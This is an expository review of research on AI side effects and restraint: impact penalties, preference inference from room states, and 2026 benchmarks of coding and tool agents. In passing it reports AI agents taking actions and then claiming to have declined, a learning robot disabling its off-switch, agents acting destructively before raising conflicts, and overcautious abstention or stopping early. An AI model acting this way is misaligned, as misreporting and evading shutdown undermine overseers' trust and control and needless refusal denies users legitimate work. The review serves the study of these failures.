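| A model's statement of her preference | None until she checks it | All of them |

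## Does learning what people leave alone prevent harmful side effects?

The woman can hold a dinner or give a reason to protect one jigsaw, but she can't teach the robot about each of the thousands of things in her house that it could disturb. When she asks it to vacuum the living room, she wants a clean carpet, but she also wants the lamp, the curtains, the cat and the jigsaw left unharmed, and she wouldn't think to say so.

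AI researchers have known a version of this difficulty since the 1960s as the frame problem. A description of an action must cover what stays the same as well as what changes, and far more stays the same. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out a similar problem with reward functions. Engineers specify the task but forget to add that no vases should break, because the vases around them are already intact. A robot that maximises such a reward gives no weight to whatever they left out, so it will drive through a vase to save a second.

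Researchers have tried to fill this gap without listing everything in the house. One strategy is to penalise the robot for changing anything. Another is to work out from the state of the house what people have been preserving.

### Penalising change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

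total reward = r − β · d.

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. The aim is a robot that walks round a vase but still breaks eggs when somebody asks for an omelette. Neither a vase nor an egg can be mended, but walking round the vase only takes slightly longer, whereas the robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

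The obvious baseline, the state of the room when the robot started, can lead the robot to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, the robot knocks the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore it once the customer has eaten it. In the living room, the same robot might try to stop the son from gluing his finished jigsaw to a board.

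An inaction baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the robot is penalized for it at every step. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

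To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot then gets one penalty for rescuing the vase, and putting it back doesn't cancel that penalty. The program also has to simulate what would happen next, because a vase the robot has just put on the belt hasn't broken yet.

The other choice is how to measure d. We could ask whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, but then any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, and a robot that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

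d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| possible states s. The current state is sₜ, the baseline state is s′, and R(x; y) is how easily the robot can get from x to y. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can reach y from x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the room contains a jigsaw and a vase, each intact or broken, and a cup that is on the table or in the kitchen. That makes eight states, and a robot that does nothing can still reach all of them. Carrying the cup to the kitchen leaves d at 0, because the robot can carry it back. If the robot permanently breaks up the jigsaw, it loses the four states in which the jigsaw is intact, half of the total, so d is 0.5. If it also breaks the vase, it loses six of the eight, and d rises to 0.75.

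A robot that could put every piece back where it was would receive no penalty for breaking up the jigsaw, since it could still reach all eight states. In another version, R shrinks with the number of steps needed to reach a state. If each step multiplies R by 0.99 and rebuilding takes 200 steps, R for the old arrangement falls from 1 to about 0.13, which restores most of the penalty for losing that state. But this penalty reflects how much work the robot would have to do, and the son would object even if the robot rebuilt his puzzle perfectly, because he wanted to do it himself.

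### What the robot could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which extends relative reachability from states to goals. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The penalty for an action a in state s is how much it changes the robot's ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

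Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could go on to earn under auxiliary goal i if it did a now, and ∅ is the null action. To keep the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the goals, Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale, which can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The robot then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Suppose the auxiliary goals are finishing the jigsaw and laying the table. If the robot does nothing now, it could later earn 10 points for the jigsaw and 5 for the table. If it boxes up the jigsaw, these become 2 and 9. The penalty is 8 + 4 = 12 and the scale is 15, so the robot loses 0.8λ points for boxing up the jigsaw. If a clear table is worth 1 point, the robot leaves the jigsaw alone only when λ is above 1.25.

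Turner and colleagues penalize the robot for becoming better at laying the table, as well as for becoming worse, because of what it might do if it expected somebody to switch it off. Once off, it could achieve nothing, so hiding from the person would improve its prospects under almost every goal. A penalty that counted only losses would not discourage it from hiding.

The designer doesn't have to know which auxiliary goals matter. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and tested the robot on small grids, where it could wedge a crate in a corner or bump into a person pacing up and down. As few as five random goals made it cautious, presumably because a wedged crate interferes with so many goals. But a version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch, because it compared actions only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. And with λ above 1, the robot never finished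 its task, because finishing ended the run and made every auxiliary goal impossible to achieve, so the penalty always exceeded the 1 point for finishing.

### Reading the state of the room

Shah and colleagues argue that doing nothing is a good standard because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot is more likely to spoil the arrangement by acting than by not acting. They therefore tried to infer people's preferences from the arrangement. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a room that people cross every day, they have probably been walking around it.

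Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), treats the room as the last frame of a film whose other frames are missing. For each candidate reward function θ, it calculates how probable that last frame is:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and the sum covers every history that could have ended there. RLSP calculates the probability of a history by assuming, much as Scobee and Sastry do, that people usually, but not always, choose better options. It then searches for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, with a mild preference for small rewards and penalties.

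A robot enters a living room for the first time and sees a half-finished jigsaw on the table. It considers two histories equally likely: the jigsaw has been there for seven evenings, or the son of the woman who lives there started it this afternoon. If the woman didn't care about the jigsaw and had a 1/2 chance of boxing it up each evening, the chance that it would still be there is 1/128 under the first history and 1 under the second, which averages to about 0.504. If she wanted it left alone, it would still be there under either history. Finding it there therefore favours restraint by a factor of about 2, compared with 128 if the robot knew it had been there for seven evenings.

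One look at a room can replace a week of recordings, provided the robot can tell how long things have been as they are. Engineers also can't delete the idle moments, since there is no recording to edit. But a room mainly preserves evidence about actions that are hard to undo. If the woman had carried the jigsaw to the sideboard on a tray every evening and then brought it back, the robot would see the same table.

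Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, explain intuitively how the program corrects a wrong guess. Suppose it estimates that the owner wants her vase broken, but the vase is intact in the present. When the program simulates backwards, the vase is intact throughout, because broken vases don't mend themselves. When it then simulates forwards from the past states it reached, using its current estimate, the owner breaks the vase. To reduce the mismatch, the program lowers its estimate of how much she would like a broken vase.

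The robot can't just maximise the inferred reward, because that reward will usually be highest for the room as it already is, so the robot would do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to a multiple of the reward for the robot's assigned task.

### Six small tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP on simulated grids in which a person, Alice, acts first and the robot then takes over. They compared it with following the stated task alone, penalising any change in a list of room features, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline. They did not test attainable utility preservation.

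| Test | Stated task alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
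| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if it knows where Alice started |

In the first test, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. Because Alice walked around the vase, RLSP infers a penalty for breaking it. It also infers a small reward for standing on carpet, because most of her possible routes happened to cross carpet.

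The next test adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that is penalized for any change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since that wouldn't help explain the state of the room, but it infers that Alice didn't want the train broken.

In the apple test, nobody gives the robot a task. It sees trees and a basket containing two apples, and knows that the basket was empty when Alice started. A robot using RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket and picks more. The penalties give the robot no reason to pick any. Picking apples may not be the right response, though. Shah and colleagues worry that a robot might pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one somebody gave it.

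RLSP also needs as input how long Alice had been acting. When Shah and colleagues set this time too short, RLSP's estimate of what she wanted became uncertain. When they set it too long, RLSP still learned what not to break, but it did worse with the apples, because picking only two in a hundred steps implies that she doesn't want them much. Overestimating the time also makes an unbroken vase look like stronger evidence that she wants it intact than it is. That did no harm in these tests, where Alice did want the vase intact, but it would make a robot too protective of things she didn't care about.

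### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last test, the vase is well away from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. RLSP is given Alice's starting position, the bottom left corner. She had no reason to go near the vase from there, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gives the vase almost no weight, and the robot walks over it. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

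The failure occurs because Alice gave up nothing by avoiding the vase, and restraint is stronger evidence of what people value when they are more tempted. It could be common in real houses, because people often protect the things they value by putting them out of the way. A family might keep its best china on top of a wardrobe, where nobody has to step round it. A robot sent to fetch a suitcase from the same wardrobe would learn nothing about the china from the family's daily movements. It might learn something if it considered histories long enough to include somebody carrying the china up there, plate by plate.

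RLSP does spare the far-away vase when it isn't told where Alice started. It then has to allow for her having set out from the purple door, from which her shortest route would have gone over the vase. Shah and colleagues observe that uncertainty improves the result here because the program considers a wider variety of histories. But it would reason the same way about an empty cardboard box in the same spot. The robot credits Alice with avoiding something that was never in her way, and it is right to spare the vase because the vase happens to be worth protecting. This may still be a sensible general policy, since walking round a cardboard box takes little effort.

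For a related reason, the method cannot learn some preferences. Shah and colleagues mention that we want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but nobody has arranged this. A robot that looks for the results of human effort would find no sign that anyone cares about the oxygen.

### The batteries

The battery tests show the opposite weakness. The toy train now stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery. There were two spare batteries when Alice started, but the robot finds only one, and the train is still running. Alice wants the train to keep running and the robot to go to the purple door. The robot's stated task includes both goals in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version.

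Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. In the easy version, the robot puts the battery in the train only if the penalty is small enough for the task to outweigh it. In the hard version, nothing outweighs the penalty, so the robot stands at the door while the train runs down. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the still-running train that Alice put a battery in the train, so the robot does the same.

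RLSP also infers that Alice doesn't want spare batteries, because disliking batteries and liking a running train would have led her to do almost the same things. The mistake doesn't matter on this grid, but in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries, a robot acting on that inference might throw them away.

### Doing nothing is not refraining

Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as having the same effect as switching the robot off for that step, so an inaction baseline describes what happens around a robot that is off. In Clarke's example, a person at a chocolate box could take one, knows this, and intends not to. A switched-off robot meets none of these conditions, so in the terms used for people, its inaction is mere not-doing.

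This matters when doing nothing does harm. Suppose the robot passes the half-finished jigsaw on its way to the bathroom, where somebody has left the bath running. Under the stepwise baseline, as Turner and colleagues note, not acting incurs no penalty. The robot therefore incurs no penalty for leaving the jigsaw alone or letting the bath overflow, but it may incur one for turning off the tap. The woman would leave the jigsaw alone out of respect for her son's wishes, but she would turn off the tap because letting the bath overflow would be neglect. The baseline treats both omissions as the same null action.

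One could defend the penalties by saying they were never meant to show what a good robot does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers on side effects use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging the robot's performance. That is fair, but it means somebody has to include the bath in the robot's task, and the penalties were supposed to save people from having to think of everything. The same paper describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for a different reference point, which is how well things would go if the robot always handed the decision to a human. That human would presumably turn off the tap, and handing over the decision is closer to what the mother does when she leaves the jigsaw for her son to decide about.

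RLSP can sometimes recognise neglect, as it did with the batteries, because it uses evidence of effort that people have already made. It has more trouble when people have been neglectful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. We can learn little from the mess about how clean he would like the room to be. Similarly, a jigsaw may have sat on a table for a year because a boy lost interest and his parents stopped noticing it. RLSP would infer from its survival that somebody wanted it there.

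### What became of the two strategies

Shah and colleagues' program had to consider every possible history, which is feasible only on small grids. Lindner and colleagues sampled histories instead, using neural networks that simulate backwards from the present. Given the same descriptions of the room, their version handled all the grids that the original had.

Lindner and colleagues then tried their method on simulated robots with moving joints. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance in roughly the same way, though it sometimes fell over. On simpler skills, it sometimes did worse than a much cruder method that just rewards the robot for staying similar to the snapshot. For running backwards, the crude method scored about 12,400 points from one snapshot and theirs scored about 5,700, while a robot trained on the true reward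 scored 13,400. The networks that simulate the past were hard to train, and in the balancing experiments they went back no more than ten steps, far too few to cover a fortnight of working around a jigsaw. Lindner and colleagues did not test side effects on these robots.

More recent work on household robots makes more modest use of the state of a room. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange objects in simulated fridges, pantries and other places, six times each. They then tested how well various programs could put further objects where a given person would want them. Programs that used both the person's earlier arrangements and the present one did better than those that used only one. The programs learn where to put new things, which is easier than learning which old things to leave alone, because the people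 who supplied the data had placed objects of the same kind.

Two other papers cast doubt on how much can be learned about people's values from their rooms. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, distinguish four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits there, it is within easy reach, it belongs with the things around it, or people would expect to find it there. None of these is the woman's reason for leaving the jigsaw on the table, and a robot could easily mistake hers for one of them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, question the assumption that people are already close to getting what they want. A family that moved in last week, for example, may not have worked out where anything should go. The paper proves that some methods can recover the preferences of people who are still learning,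 but that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

Researchers have also developed the penalties further. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a form of attainable utility preservation as one of five objectives in strict order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. In the one-round version of his model, "inaction" means that the world stays exactly as it was. This would be a problem in a living room, because the robot would be penalized for changes the son made, much as it was in the sushi restaurant. But since waiting for approval comes first, the robot would ask before touching the jigsaw. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller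 AI models, and continually adjust λ to keep the rate of bad outcomes below a chosen limit.

Excessive caution remains a problem in work on language-model agents. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, reduced success to zero in every run. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one team that may harm another, absent team. A side-effect penalty cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5. Feedback on the actual effects of their earlier changes seemed to help them choose safer ways of doing a favour without refusing it. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on unrequested changes by such agents has tested finished systems rather than tried to train agents to avoid making them.

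### Could a robot use both?

RLSP fails on the far-away vase and the penalties fail on the batteries, so it is natural to combine them. Suppose walking over the vase would save the robot 0.1 points, the inferred reward for a running train is 2 points, and the penalty for any irreversible change is 0.5 points. The robot then goes around the vase, because the penalty is more than the 0.1 points it would save, and uses the battery, because the penalty is less than the 2 points it would gain. Any penalty between 0.1 and 2 points would lead it to make both choices correctly.

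The combination still fails in two cases. If the train is new and nobody has ever changed its battery, the inferred reward is zero and the penalty blocks the change. If walking over the vase would save 3 points, a penalty large enough to protect the vase would also block the battery change that keeps the train running. So the combined method works when people have left clear evidence of the changes they want and the robot has little to gain from breaking things they never went near.

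Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, built something close to this. Their robot has two estimates of what a person wants, one of which can come from RLSP, and neither of which it fully trusts. It turns them into a range of possible reward functions and measures the impact of an action by how much it would reduce, on average, what the robot could still achieve under them:

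impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Qᵣ(s, ∅) − Qᵣ(s, a), 0).

Turner and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, which discourages any plan that will eventually have a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract it only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot can start on such a plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option.

One test of this used a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. When one estimate favours cake and the other favours toast, the robot should make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop until it knows more. The robot did this more reliably with the paper's main methods than with the alternatives, though it sometimes did nothing. In another test, the kitchen already contained a cake, from which RLSP inferred a slight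 liking for cakes, and the stated task was to make cake. Six of the seven ways of combining the estimates led the robot to bake another one.

The exception treated both estimates as noisy measurements, so it couldn't rule out that the person disliked cake, and the robot didn't bake. The same doubt would be useful with the far-away vase, to which the stated task gives no weight and RLSP gives almost none. A method that takes each weight from one estimate or the other will treat the vase as nearly worthless, and the robot will probably break it. The exception would still allow that the vase might matter, so the robot would probably spare it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the more a robot relies on what its sources agree on, the less protection it has when they are all wrong.

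If a robot of this kind were told to clear the living-room table, it could take the cups and plates to the kitchen and stop when only the jigsaw was left. Krasheninnikov and colleagues intend the pause as a chance to learn more about what people want, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred. The robot in the living room could then ask the woman about just the jigsaw instead of everything in the house, but only if it had doubts about the jigsaw.

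## Do language-model agents learn when to leave things alone?

Coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit programs, also have to judge when to leave something alone. A software team can pass its bug reports to an agent and let it change the code unsupervised. Sometimes the agent should change nothing, for instance when someone has already fixed the bug but nobody closed the report. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents can tell when to leave things alone.

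### Bugs that somebody had already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a test built from 200 real bug reports. Agents received each report with a version of the program that already contained the developers' fix. The right response was abstention, which means not making a change that the agent could have made. Agents could still add tests, comments or documentation. The five models tested made needless changes to the code in 35 to 65 per cent of cases, even though they could run the program and read a log of past changes whose latest entry was the fix.

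For two of the models, Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the instructions. By default, the agent saw only the bug report. Other versions told it to edit the code, to reproduce the bug and then fix it, or to reproduce the bug and make no changes if it was no longer there. They also tested the first and last versions on 150 programs that contained a failed attempt at a fix, which did need changes. The table shows how often the agents left the code unchanged, which was right for the fixed bugs and wrong for the partly fixed ones.

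| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6, fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, fixed | Sonnet 4.6, partly fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

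Telling agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Naming abstention as an option helped both models a great deal. To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues had another model read through the logs of what Sonnet did. Under both of the instructions that mentioned reproducing the bug, Sonnet acknowledged in about 80 per cent of runs that the bug was already fixed. But when the instructions didn't mention abstaining, it left the code alone in only 65.5 per cent of runs, so it must sometimes have edited code that it knew was working. (The model that read the logs made mistakes of its own, so these shares are approximate.)

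The agents made needless changes in more than a third of cases under the default instructions, which did not tell them to fix the issue. The third version of the instructions ends with that order, so obedience could explain needless changes under that version, but not under the default one.

Letting GPT-5.4 mini think for longer made little difference. Correct abstention rose from 61.5 per cent at the lowest of four settings to 65.8 per cent at the highest, with a margin of error of about 7 points. In the main experiment, the same model had abstained in 60.5 per cent of cases at the highest setting, so two runs at that setting differed by more than the lowest and highest settings did. A small benefit is still possible. The significance test used only the order of the four results, and even a perfect order gives a p-value of 0.083, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of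 0.05.

More worryingly, the instruction that worked best on fixed bugs also made the agents more likely to abstain on partly fixed bugs, where the code was still broken. Under that instruction, Sonnet abstained on 80.5 per cent of fixed bugs and 81.3 per cent of partly fixed ones. Its abstention therefore gives a Bayes factor of 0.99 for "fixed" over "partly fixed", which is almost no evidence either way. For GPT-5.4 mini the factor is 0.95.

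This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a weaker model had failed to fix the partly fixed bugs, so they were probably harder. Abstention also distinguishes fixed bugs from untouched ones better than from partly fixed ones. Sonnet fixed about 72 per cent of the untouched bugs, so it can't have abstained on more than 28 per cent of them. Abstention therefore favours "fixed" over "untouched" by a factor of at least 2.9.

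### Tasks that always call for a change

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents edit too readily because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If nearly all of those tasks require a change to the code, training rarely rewards the model for leaving code alone.

SWE-bench Verified, the standard set of programming tasks from which FixedBench takes its bugs, shows how such a collection can arise. Researchers gathered proposed changes to open-source programs and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that edited at least one test file. They also required at least one test to fail before the change and pass after it. Software engineers then removed tasks with vague descriptions or unreasonably strict tests.

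Each of these steps makes sense for testing whether a model can fix bugs. But when a maintainer closes a report because she finds that the program works, her decision can't become a task, since there is no code change to collect. Recordings of games and robots at least include idle moments before filters delete them. And since every SWE-bench task starts with a failing test, an agent that changes nothing scores zero on all of them.

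SWE-bench Verified is a test, not a training set, so its construction shows only what training tasks would be like if developers chose them the same way. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test their conjecture, which would require training two copies of a model, one with some already-fixed bugs among its tasks and one without. Their results fit the conjecture, but they would also fit a model that simply assumes that people's bug reports are correct.

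### Pairs of tasks

An agent that never did anything would get a perfect score on the fixed bugs. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings where agents can do things like cancel flights, send money or delete files. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the surroundings or the available tools. In one task the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should decline or ask a question, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent.

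The scores of 17 models ranged from 33.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 just behind at 59.4. On average, the models were right on 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should abstain. If success on the two tasks in a pair were independent, models would get both right in about 48 per cent of pairs (0.806 × 0.591). The actual average was 45.7 per cent. Being able to do a task therefore doesn't seem to make a model more likely to abstain when it should.

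In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten of the runs where the task involved changing something. Anyone who read only the agent's closing message would count these runs as abstentions. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 17.8 per cent of runs, the agent took no action but didn't say that it was declining. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user doesn't find out that anything is wrong.

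The risk of doing damage had surprisingly little effect on how often models abstained correctly. They did so on 58.5 per cent of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for information. We might have hoped for more caution where a mistake could be irreversible, which is what side-effect penalties are meant to produce.

### What the agent can see

Whether an agent holds back also depends on what its tools return. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to do things such as cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when there were two reservations in that name. An agent should open the second reservation or ask which one the user means. They varied what a search returned and measured how often the agent went ahead without asking. They tested 36 earlier models and, in October 2026, three of the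 newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returns | Earlier models that act (average) | Newest models that act (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
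| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models did much better than the earlier ones when the search results included a warning. When the search reported two matches but showed only one, they always looked up the other and never cancelled anything. Without a warning, they almost always cancelled the reservation they were shown.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that case. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one reservation or two, it must act equally often in both situations until it asks somebody. For a similar reason, we can't tell from fifty identical evenings whether the woman is showing restraint or has never noticed the jigsaw.

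An extra line in the instructions limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. When the search reported two matches, this lowered the rate at which the earlier models acted from 54 to 9 per cent. But it also made most of them more than 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one reservation and they should have gone ahead. Gloaguen and colleagues' best instruction had a similar drawback.

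The user's claims could also make agents more or less careful. When a record showed that a folder contained a file, earlier models deleted the folder in 67 per cent of runs if the user said nothing about its contents, but in only 28 per cent if the user had said it was empty. When a search had returned two reservations, a user's claim that there was only one raised the share of runs in which the models acted from 65 to 78 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models check claims about the thing they are going to change, but trust claims about other things.

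More thinking helped gpt-oss-120b a great deal. The model looked up the second reservation in under 10 per cent of runs at the lowest thinking setting and over 90 per cent at the highest, where it almost never cancelled the wrong way. This need not conflict with the result for GPT-5.4 mini. Thinking longer about the reservation led to one more search, which provided the information needed to decide. On FixedBench, the agents often found that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway, so further thinking was less useful.

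### Checking before leaving something alone

An agent can also leave something alone too soon. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FROM EVIDENCE TO ACTION*, tested this with a set of tasks called SafeActBench. If a customer asks for a refund because a shop charged her twice, for example, the agent has to establish that the second charge is a duplicate and that the shop's rules allow a refund. In 175 of the 656 cases, the right result is to do nothing, but an agent passes only if it makes the necessary checks first.

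Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two different programs for connecting it to its tools. Success on these 175 cases ranged from 34.3 to 72.6 per cent. Agents stopped before finishing the checks in 21.7 to 62.9 per cent of cases, which seems to account for more than half of the failures in every combination of model and program. Recent models also stopped early, Claude Opus 5 in at least 34.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in at least 29.7 per cent. On FixedBench, an agent that gave up early would have passed, because it would have left the code unchanged.

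SafeActBench therefore comes closer to testing for refraining. Its scoring would fail a woman who left the jigsaw on the table because she never noticed it, and pass one who found out whose it was and then left it there, even if she left it because she was tired. Lin and colleagues say that their scoring covers what agents looked up and did, and cannot establish what a model relied on.

In a further experiment on 43 cases that normally called for an action, they hid a record that the agent needed to see first. Three agents still acted in about half of these cases (23, 20 and 23). When the requester added that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents became more cautious and acted in only 6, 10 and 6 cases. As with the supposedly empty folder, the requester's claim may have drawn the agents' attention to something they would otherwise have overlooked.

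None of these tests can show whether an agent holds back for the same reasons as people. A maintainer might leave working code alone because other programs depend on it, or because it belongs to another team. An agent gets the same credit on FixedBench whether it acts on either of these reasons or only follows an instruction to abstain. FixedBench also contains no examples of maintainers leaving code alone, since the researchers determined the right answer when they prepared each task. An agent could get every case right without learning anything from what people refrain from doing.

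A test could separate the maintainer's two reasons with a contrasting pair, like the one built around the son's request. Suppose the other team invited the change. She would go ahead if she had held back only because the code belonged to them, but not if she was worried about breaking other programs.

### A bias towards inaction

When language models give moral advice, they can have the opposite problem, a bias toward inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Anyone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes and then no, while anyone who thinks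 it should live would answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times is choosing inaction regardless of the outcome.

Eight models, most of them small or fairly old, answered no both times in 6.3 to 55.0 per cent of the dilemmas. These figures overstate how common the bias is across moral questions, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which five ethical theories, as represented by a language model, gave conflicting answers. The average was about 30 per cent for the chosen dilemmas and 12 per cent for a sample of the rest. Since "no" always stands for inaction, a model that tends to say no would get the same score as one that prefers inaction.

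The woman's restraint is different from this bias. She would say no if we asked whether she would box up the jigsaw, but yes if we asked whether she would stop her sister from boxing it up, because she wants it to stay where it is. A model with a bias towards inaction would also leave the jigsaw alone, but it would let the sister box it up.

This bias does not necessarily conflict with the coding agents' readiness to act. A model that gives advice can answer a question completely by saying no, whereas a coding agent that returns no changes may appear not to have done its job. Both results could come from models giving whatever response usually counts as satisfactory. That would also explain why telling coding agents that abstaining was acceptable helped so much. This remains a guess, because the eight models in Lee and colleagues' main comparison did not include any of the five models tested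 on FixedBench. If it is right, the same model might box up a jigsaw when told to tidy, and advise leaving a bath to overflow because turning off the tap would mean intervening.

Correcting one bias can make the other worse. When Lee and colleagues had models state a moral principle before answering, the models answered "no" both times less often, and many of their answers became consistent. But they also answered "yes" both times more often, which means they favoured stepping in whatever the outcome.

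### Newer models and training

No one seems to have published a rerun of FixedBench on newer models. The closest evidence comes from bugs that did need fixing. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined successful solutions by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They undid each block of changes in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

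On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's solution were unneeded, compared with about 14 per cent in the developers' solutions. Under a stricter check, which also looked at how the program behaved on other inputs, the agents did 4.5 points worse than the developers, but this check probably favoured the developers because it used their solutions as its standard. On both checks, the agents were much closer to the developers than the size of their changes suggests. The typical model changed more than twice as many lines as the developers did, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

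So newer agents seem reasonably disciplined when there is something to fix. Each of these tasks began with a failing test, however, so the results don't show whether agents would leave the code alone if the bug had already been fixed. Goel and colleagues also found that agents wrote 83 per cent of the unneeded code while making the fix, and hardly any while exploring or debugging. Cleaning up after debugging would therefore remove little of it, and they recommend addressing the problem partly through training.

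Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training reduced needless edits to single functions. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should train for restraint separately from success at tasks. But no one seems to have published an experiment that trains coding agents on already-fixed bugs and measures whether they learn to leave the code alone.

Adding such bugs to the training tasks would not be enough if the reward depended only on passing tests. The tests already pass once a bug has been fixed, so an agent that makes a harmless edit gets the same reward as one that makes none. Needless edits would have to be scored as failures.

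Even then, the agent might learn to avoid difficult bugs. Suppose it earns 1 point for fixing a broken program or leaving a fixed one alone, and nothing otherwise. Let P be the probability that the bug is already fixed, and s the agent's chance of fixing it if it isn't. Abstaining earns P on average and editing earns (1 − P)s, so abstaining is better whenever

P > s / (1 + s).

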